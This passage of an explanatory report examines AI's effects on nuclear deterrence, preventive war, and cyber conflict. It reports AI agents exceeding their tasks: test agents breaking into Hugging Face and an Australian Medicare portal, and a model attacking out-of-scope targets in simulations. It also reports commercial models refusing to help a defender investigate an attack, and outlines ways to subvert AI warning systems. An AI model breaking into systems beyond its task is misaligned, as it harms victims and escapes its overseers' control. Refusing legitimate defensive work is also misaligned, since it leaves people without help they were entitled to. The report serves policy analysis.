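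Geist and Lohn propose limiting the weapons instead of the software. An attacker would have to fire from close range, so states could agree not to base suitable missiles within a certain distance of each other's mobile launchers. Inspectors could check where missiles are much more easily than they could check what an algorithm can do.

Some countermeasures also make accidents more likely. Crews who drive their launchers faster will crash more often. Submarines that avoid using their radios are harder to find but harder to call back. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior commanders decide when to fire, which protects its ability to retaliate but lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake.

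### False alarms

A government can also protect its missiles by planning to launch them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Geist and Lohn think Russia has moved towards this posture because it lost confidence in its mobile missiles. It has reinvested in the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that would probably not survive a first strike without active defences. Launching on warning makes counterforce strikes less attractive, but it requires leaders to trust the warning. Missiles take less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China.

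Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in 100,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 0.1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on a day without one. Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real only about 1 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

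P(attack given alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

An officer who receives an alarm on a quiet day should therefore assume that the system has malfunctioned, as Petrov did in 1983. But if the chance of an attack that day is one in 100, as it might be in a crisis, the same alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time. That figure depends on the one-in-100 estimate, which comes from people who are frightened and short of sleep.

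AI could help by reducing false alarms. If it made them ten times rarer, an alarm on a quiet day would be real about 9 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. Detecting every attack instead of 99 per cent of them would make almost no difference to that figure. However, it would be very hard to confirm that a system was this reliable. It would produce one false alarm per 10,000 days, or about one every 27 years, so engineers would have to rely on simulations to test it. They would also have to train it on simulated attacks, because no nuclear exchange has ever taken place.

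Independent sensors offer better protection. The United States has satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles in flight. If each kind has the error rates in the example and they fail independently, about 91 per cent of the alarms raised by both on a quiet day are real. In November 1979, computers at the American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack after someone loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and stood down.

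AI could weaken this safeguard if the same model interprets both the satellite and the radar data. A single flaw in the model could then make the two appear to agree, and the officers might have no easy way to look at the raw signals. A government that trusted the model might also put fewer officers on watch.

An enemy could make matters worse deliberately by subverting an AI system. Geist and Lohn describe three ways to do this: hacking the system, corrupting its training data, and feeding it inputs that it will misread. People usually fear that someone will fake an attack, but it is just as dangerous for a government to believe wrongly that it can hide one. If it thinks the other side's AI will classify a certain pattern of launches as harmless, it might be tempted to strike first.

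### What nuclear states are adopting

Public evidence about AI in nuclear forces is poor. Kimball (2026) says in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their nuclear command and control. The Irregular Warfare Center likewise describes integration "at speed". Neither source identifies a particular system.

"AI in nuclear command and control" can also mean very different things. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions: managing the forces (for example, predicting when a submarine needs a new pump), planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces (for example, transmitting a launch order). A government that uses AI only to predict when pumps need replacing could truthfully say that it uses AI in nuclear command and control.

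More is known about Russia's intentions than about its working systems. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to pass launch authority to surviving commanders if an attack cut off the leadership. Geist and Lohn report that Russian media say it still exists and uses some form of AI. Analysts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever complete. Russia has also advertised Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would have to navigate across an ocean by itself.

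The United States has been more cautious about its nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use, and other nuclear states have made related pledges. AI is spreading quickly elsewhere in the Pentagon. Erin Dumbacher, in Foreign Affairs, mentions GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon employees AI tools. She argues that humans must stay in control of early warning until engineers can prevent models from generating false information.

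The AI that matters most for nuclear deterrence may be outside the nuclear forces. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, warns that conventional systems could give leaders less time to decide, push them towards action with advice they can't examine, and threaten second-strike forces. A pledge about who authorises a nuclear launch doesn't address these risks. The software that found targets for American commanders in Iran was built for conventional war, but a Russian or Chinese general could reasonably ask whether similar software might find mobile missiles.

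In a possible example of this overlap, Kimball writes that India used autonomous weapons with AI-aided targeting to attack infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during the two countries' 2025 war. He doesn't name the site or the weapon, so it is hard to judge how much AI contributed to the attack.

### Whether deterrence will hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold. Their best argument is that nobody could test a disarming strike in advance, even if an AI system appeared to have located every Chinese weapon. A president would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy and that thousands of steps would go right the first time. Submarines alone make this extremely risky, since one that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. Destroying the enemy's command network might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example,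 carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed.

The main weakness of this argument is that it assumes the defender has time to respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could undo mutual deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could create dangerous periods when one side's AI improves faster than the other side can adapt. An ocean-wide sensor network would take years to build, and rivals would notice it. But better software for analysing data that a state already collects might give no outward sign, so the defender might not know that it needed new decoys.

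Leaders with a secret breakthrough would also have to be convinced that it worked, and armed forces test and adopt new systems slowly, so a deliberate disarming strike is unlikely. But a defender can still panic over a breakthrough that never happened. Geist and Lohn warned in 2018 that AI might be most destabilising when it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". Participants in their workshops expected the greatest danger soon after a new capability appeared, when neither side understood its limits.

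Horowitz expects states to be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are in their second strike. If so, the United States, with its quiet submarines and access to two oceans, has little reason to automate its warning or launch systems, while a country with a small arsenal and few places to hide it has much more reason to do so. Lieber and Press expect weaker nuclear states to struggle most as sensors improve, so the governments with the greatest incentive to hand decisions to machines may also have the least money to test those machines.

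Whether nuclear deterrence survives also affects how much a state could gain from leading in AI. According to a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, if deterrence survives, the winner of a race for the most advanced AI will not be able to rule the world. If deterrence is in doubt, states that are falling behind will take serious risks to preserve their ability to strike back, no matter who is winning.

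## Could a race for the most capable AI lead to war?

A state that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to fight while it is still strong. Japan's leaders were in this position in 1941, when an oil embargo was weakening their country every month, and they chose a war they had little chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war, as distinct from pre-emptive war, in which a state strikes because it thinks the enemy is about to attack. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND considers preventive attack the most relevant path from an AI race to war. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The Chinese or US government might be tempted to attack if it expected to lose the race to build AGI.

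### The commitment problem

War is puzzling because it destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. They could divide the prize roughly according to their chances of winning and avoid the destruction. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. One is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has reasons to bluff. The other, called the commitment problem, is that even if both sides prefer a bargain to war today, nothing can hold a rising state to that bargain once it has become stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind several kinds of war that had seemed unrelated.

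Suppose a declining state has a 0.6 probability of winning a war today, but only 0.2 after its rival's AI breakthrough. The winner takes the whole prize, worth 1, and war damage reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1. Fighting today is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the declining state.

If the state keeps the peace, the most its rival can concede before the breakthrough is the entire prize. After the breakthrough, the declining state could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so its rival has no reason to leave it more than that. Let d be the weight that the declining state's leaders put on the time after the breakthrough, and 1 − d the weight they put on the time before it. Peace is then worth at most:

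(1 − d) × 1 + d × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9d

War is the better choice if this is less than 0.5, which happens when d exceeds about 0.56. Leaders who care only a little more about the future than about the present would attack, even if their rival offered them everything in dispute today. A guaranteed 0.5 for ever would prevent the war. The rival might gladly promise it, but both sides know that the rival would have no reason to keep the promise.

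A smaller shift is less dangerous. If the declining state would still win with probability 0.55 after the breakthrough, its rival would have to leave it 0.45. Peace would then be worth up to 1 − 0.55d to the declining state, which would gain from war only if d exceeded about 0.91.

The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose leaders put 5 per cent of the weight on the current year and 95 per cent on everything after it. If their chance of winning falls by two percentage points a year, war is worth 0.50 now and 0.48 next year. Keeping the peace this year is worth up to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.48, or about 0.506, which is slightly better than fighting now. If the chance falls by four points a year, peace is worth at most about 0.487, so they attack. A fall from 0.6 to 0.2 in their chance of winning therefore leads to war if it takes ten years, but need not if it takes twenty.

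These results assume that the leaders can foresee the shift and that a war would stop it. If they gave the breakthrough a one-in-ten chance and expected the balance to stay the same otherwise, d would have to exceed about 0.93 in the first example. An attack that only delayed the breakthrough would be worth less than 0.5.

The declining state's losses from war matter most. If they equalled 0.6 of the prize instead of 0.1, fighting today would be worth nothing, and no shift in power could make it worthwhile. Losses in a nuclear war could easily be greater than that. Preventive strikes on weapons programmes have usually hit countries without nuclear weapons, such as Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025, and governments have often held back even against those countries. The Kennedy administration considered using force against China's nuclear programme in 1963 but did not attack, and China tested its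 first bomb the following year.

A rising state could also try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit itself not to abuse a decisive lead in AI against its adversaries. It finds that this would be difficult if the adversaries were very confident that the United States would both gain such a lead and abuse it. If they were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. The arithmetic supports this, since the temptation to fight falls quickly as the breakthrough becomes less certain.

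### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that felt threatened would probably try something short of war first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that no great power could let a rival race towards it alone. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger them if it lost control, so other states would have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

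They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would start by spying on a rival's project. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could covertly degrade the training runs (the long computations that produce a model), then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. States that expected this response would not make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They combine it with measures to keep chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and with investment to keep their own country competitive. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version for general readers in TIME, they put the United States in the threatened position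 by imagining that Beijing has taken the lead and is close to AI that can improve itself.

MAIM works only if each side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellites can find a large data centre, but Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, explains in the Perry World House volume that they would miss a lot. A country can use computing power in another country, the same chips can serve many purposes, and a better algorithm can get much more out of those chips.

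Even with perfect information, a government would still have to decide when to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think-tank IAPS, points out that there is no discrete threshold, because China would care about the size of the gap between its own capabilities and America's. Hendrycks and colleagues do name a warning sign, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They also propose inspections, with AI doing some of the checking so that companies need not reveal their secrets. Inspections would help, but two governments that trusted each other enough to allow them would have less need to threaten sabotage.

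It is also doubtful whether sabotage would work. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published by RAND, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are easier, but engineers can usually restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect this kind of deterrence to slow AI but not halt it permanently. A delay might be enough for a state that is six months behind and can use the time to catch up, but a state five years behind would have to attack repeatedly and risk war each time.

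Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block the attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. Threatening to respond in kind would not necessarily protect the leader. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might accept the loss of both sides' AI projects, because its own is worth less.

The most serious objection is that an attack could escalate. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that an adversary might expect a limited attack to stay limited, even one that used conventional or tactical nuclear weapons. But a cyberattack that cuts the power to a data centre could look to the victim like the start of a much larger attack, and missiles that hit one would kill people on the victim's own soil. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better security could make the standoff more dangerous, because if companies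 learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments should agree in advance on what the steps of escalation mean, so that nobody mistakes covert sabotage for the start of a war, and should put data centres far from cities. Both measures would limit the damage from an attack, but they would do little to prevent one by a government that had misjudged its rival's progress. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had that danger in mind when they predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also thinks the Cold War analogy is backwards, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to do so.

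His alternative is for the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make those projects hard to destroy by dispersing, hiding and duplicating them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want an AI industry that can survive an attack. MAIM, by contrast, depends on AI projects being vulnerable, since a state can't deter a project it can't damage. Although a data centre inside a mountain reassures its owner, a rival may see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Resilience still seems the safer policy while nobody knows whether such a bid could succeed, because it doesn't require a president to decide, on poor evidence, when to start a war.

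### How far and how fast power could shift

The case for preventive war fails if AI changes the balance of power slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it will. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption is slow because companies have to change how they work, and in dangerous fields they also have to prove that a system is safe. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around the new source of power. On this view, a country that developed a remarkable model would not have a much stronger army within months.

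Their view has some historical support. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts between states as "exceedingly rare". Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither side faces a rival that has suddenly pulled ahead in everything. But armed forces can adopt some kinds of AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. Software for breaking into computer networks, for example, needs no new buildings, so a state could use it as soon as it worked.

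Fearon, whose article set out the commitment problem, doubts that AGI gives states much reason for preventive war. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he argues that AGI will not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. AI would make a state stronger in a fight but would not help it much in such a crisis. Even a perfect missile defence might not change this, because an enemy could smuggle in small nuclear bombs along drug-trafficking routes.

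He also objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics permit. If we accept such arguments, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once, and racing would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with the result. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is true, but a government would still need some way to decide how much risk of nuclear war to accept to avoid a danger it can't describe.

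Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that AI will cause a preventive war. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

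AI companies report that their models already do much of the work of building new ones. Anthropic, in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), said that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although its own models made the ratings. Outside evidence suggests more limited abilities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results.

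If AI were greatly accelerating AI research, the best models should be improving faster and faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index, found that the top score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen fairly steadily, by 14 or 15 points a year, in data up to September 2026. Nobody has yet shown a sustained acceleration caused by AI doing AI research, though the index might not yet show one that began this year.

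For now, the evidence favours the sceptics on speed. But Mueller notes that the actual pace matters less than what leaders believe about it. An official in Beijing who read that Claude's share of Anthropic's research had risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in seven months could reasonably wonder what it would be in another seven. Brundage worries that governments might think they had only weeks or months to act, whereas the Cold War powers had years to work out the rules of deterrence.

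Chinese leaders don't seem to be thinking this way yet. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese views describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy its work and apply it better. A government with that plan would have reason to spy on American laboratories but not to bomb them.

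### Chips and Taiwan

The competition already causes friction over the chips that AI developers need. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, though not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let the American chip designer Nvidia sell approved customers in China its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best. But in August 2026 Nvidia still assumed in its revenue forecast that it would sell nothing to Chinese data centres.

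These export controls can look to Washington like a peaceful substitute for preventive war, since they are meant to stop a rival from catching up, but to Beijing they can look like the cause of a dangerous shift in power. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to the standard model of preventive war and finds that they may reduce the temptation to attack because they leave less to win. The barriers in that model don't affect the balance of power, though, whereas chip controls are supposed to change it. That makes chip controls closer to what the paper calls "hassling", costly action that interferes with the shift in power. If the controls work, China becomes the declining state in the worked example. If they fail, America may come to see itself as the declining state, with one of its peaceful options already used.

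Taiwan makes this more dangerous because its factories produce a large share of the world's most advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. As long as the United States and China both depend on these factories, both have a reason to avoid a war that would probably wreck them. Export controls weaken that reason for China because it would lose less if the factories making chips it isn't allowed to buy were destroyed. It might even welcome the damage to America's lead.

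Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons is also less reassuring in the case of Taiwan, which has none. Taiwan's security depends partly on whether American forces could reach it and survive, and those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. Fearon accepts that a lead in AI-assisted targeting could help China disable them early in an attack. Mueller adds that once a war over Taiwan had begun, either side might try to weaken or coerce the other by attacking its AI industry, even if AI had nothing to do with the decision to fight.

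China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, so AI would probably not be the root cause of a war over the island, but it could affect the timing. A Chinese leader willing to wait twenty years for Taiwan might attack sooner if he became convinced that American AI would make an attack impossible within three years.

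## Can AI-driven attacks and runaway agents set states against each other?

Cyber attacks were damaging relations between states before AI agents could carry them out. In July 2022, hackers shut down many of Albania's online government services. Albania blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. In September, Albania broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iran's embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Albania's investigators were looking for people who worked for a government. If an AI agent had carried out the attack, they would also have had to determine whether anyone had intended it.

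Attribution means establishing who is behind an attack. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report by European and Chinese experts, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution. Investigators trace code and computers, a government decides whether to publicly blame someone, and lawyers assess whether the attack counts as the act of a state. Governments often make public accusations without making the legal case. Technical evidence can also be misleading. Hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted code that pointed to North Korea, and the United States did not charge the Russian officers it held responsible until 2020.

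Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2026, argue that attacks become much harder to trace to the people behind them when a few people run large numbers of agents. Human hackers often give themselves away through their working hours, favourite tools or spelling mistakes, but agents built on the same widely available model may behave alike whoever runs them.

Intent is even harder to judge. An intruder in a power company's network may be there to copy documents or to cut off the electricity later, and the first steps look much the same. The difference matters legally because the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to international law in cyberspace, concludes that customary law does not prohibit espionage as such, according to the think-tank interface. If the intruder is an AI agent, the intrusion may also be an accident. A government would struggle to prove that its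 agent really had escaped, and it could falsely claim an escape to excuse an attack it had ordered.

### The cases of 2025 and 2026

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, blames a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented login details. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attribution but released little technical evidence that outsiders could check, so a private company had accused a foreign state of spying largely on the basis of records that only it held.

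On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into its network and reached some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the model that powered the attack. A few days later, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing for cyber skills (Hendrix, 2026). An independent review by METR found that roughly 700 agents had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI said that the models were running with reduced safeguards and had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

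For several days, a company of AI specialists could not tell whether a breach came from a runaway test, criminals or a foreign state. It found out because OpenAI investigated and admitted responsibility. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) lists similar breaches by Anthropic's models at three companies and by a Meta model at another.

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the Australian government's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address for public tip-offs, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's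 office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September while attending the General Assembly in New York, the same day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of Australia's "extreme concern". He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said a new taskforce would consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

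Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, began with an apology. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that the company's agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, and that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Australian government is considering making it compulsory to report such incidents and plans an AI safety law in 2027.

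Australia was angry at the company and treated the breach as a corporate failure. That was easier because the United States is its closest ally and the stolen material was mostly dull. Chinese or Iranian officials who found the same agent in one of their ministries would have had less reason to believe it was an accident, especially since OpenAI had signed an agreement in May to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified systems.

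### Who answers for a company's agent?

The *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the UN's International Law Commission, set out the main rules. Courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Applied to AI agents, the attribution rules work roughly as follows.

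| Who runs the agent | Is its conduct attributable to the state? |
|---|---|
| An army, ministry or intelligence service | Yes, probably even if the agent exceeds its orders (Articles 4 and 7) |
| A company using public powers that the law has given it | Yes, probably with the same extension (Articles 5 and 7) |
| A company or gang acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Yes, if the victim can prove it (Article 8) |
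| A company whose action the state later adopts as its own | Yes, to the extent that the state adopts it (Article 11) |
| A company acting for itself | No |

The Medicare breach belongs in the last row. OpenAI is a private company, and there is no sign that the American government ordered the test or adopted the result. Regulating or subsidising a company is not enough to make its conduct an act of the state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for every abuse by the Nicaraguan rebels it armed and financed, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of those operations.

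The American government could still be at fault for failing to prevent the harm. A state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights, and Verfassungsblog (2024) suggests this duty could extend to harm by rogue autonomous systems. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the Partnership on AI, calls the duty to take care over agents arguable, and points out that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, but an agent may do something nobody expected. In June, Washington could plausibly have said it knew nothing, since OpenAI itself did not yet know. After the summer's disclosures, a government that lets developers run such tests without oversight will find it harder to say it couldn't have foreseen another breach.

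Foreseeability also matters in deciding what caused the harm. International Law Blog (2026) distinguishes factual causation, where the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, where the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The Medicare breach would not have happened without OpenAI's test, but it is much less clear whether a regulator's failure to supervise that test was also a legal cause.

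The Articles contain nothing on how closely a government must supervise AI developers, how soon it must warn another state, or how to treat an act that no person decided on. They refer to organs, persons and entities. An AI agent is none of these, so lawyers have to treat what it does as the conduct of whoever deployed it. The Articles also set no standard of proof for cyber attacks. Chatham House (2026) finds that international law has important limits even in dealing with human proxies, such as criminal hackers who work for a state.

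*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a proposal that would treat whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate questions, so that answering one would not settle the others. The separation would help in the Australian case, where everyone knows who deployed the agent, but it could not create a duty that states have never agreed to.

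Victims are therefore left mostly with domestic law. Hugging Face's chief executive said he would not sue for now and that American law needed amending, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Australia can summon a company that wants to do business there, but GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* warns that a small state may find nobody it can readily compel.

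The law allows an injured state to respond with countermeasures, meaning proportionate steps that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against a state responsible for a wrongful act. A government that wants to retaliate therefore has a reason to claim that the company's government was involved, or at least negligent.

Such claims will become more believable as governments hire private hackers. In August 2026 a US presidential memorandum ordered a programme under which companies may conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under federal control. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not rule out using AI agents. If an agent entered the wrong network by mistake, the United States could hardly say that the company alone was responsible. The memorandum also lets companies target a group unless US intelligence can clearly show that it is tied to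 a foreign government, so a company could attack people whom another state regards as its own.

### From a dispute to a conflict

As of early December 2026, no AI-driven attack or runaway agent is known to have led to armed conflict. Hackers used Claude to take large amounts of data from Mexican government agencies in an operation that began in December 2025. In August 2026 Taiwan reported an unprecedented AI-assisted attack and suspected groups linked to China, but neither Taiwan nor Mexico responded with force.

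This fits the longer record of cyber operations, which interface describes as a tool states use to manage their rivalry rather than escalate it. But that has worked partly because human hackers usually know which targets would provoke a war, and their superiors can tell them to stop. An agent pursuing a narrow goal might not recognise that a server belongs to a hospital or an early-warning station. If it broke into a warning system during a crisis, the other government would have to decide within minutes whether someone was blinding it before an attack. The AI-incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would help then if the agent's owner already knew what had happened, but in the Australian case OpenAI took weeks to find out.

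### Attackers and defenders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured a rapid rise in their cyber skills. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026), the institute found that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend.

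Its most relevant finding for runaway agents came in September. According to The Next Web's "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests", a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were simulated and the testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, so these figures do not measure how likely a released product is to misbehave. Test tasks also have a clear goal, whereas real networks are messy and may have staff who notice an intruder and respond. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches nevertheless show that models can reach real targets.

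AI doesn't necessarily favour attackers. Defenders have the same models, and because they have access to their own code, they can search it for flaws before anyone else does. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders can repair such vulnerabilities, but attackers can exploit any they reach first.

The best-documented example of defence with AI is the response of Hugging Face, an American company, to an attack by American models. Its software used a language model to pick out the attack from routine security alerts. Other agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company says would usually take days. But commercial American models refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an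 open model that it could run on its own computers. The model is Chinese, as Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

This is the victim's own account, and the AI raised the alarm only after the intruders were inside. It still suggests that a well-equipped defender can keep up, but most public agencies are not well equipped. The Hugging Face breach prompted the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security authority, to publish advice on 24 July about the opportunities and risks of capable agents. An agent had accessed the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, and nobody in Canberra had noticed. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", which makes the failure to notice it more worrying.

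AI will probably help large technology companies defend themselves before it helps ministries and hospitals that run old software and take months to fix it. The same gap could open between countries. In SBS's *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?*, a critic named Walsh complains that Anthropic did not share Mythos with any bank outside the United States. A government whose banks remain exposed while American banks are patched may come to see access to a frontier model as a matter of national security.

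### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and mixed. The only randomised laboratory trial so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Its 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, attempted harmless tasks resembling parts of the work needed to produce a virus. Some used only the internet, while others also used language models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

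Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models also date from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

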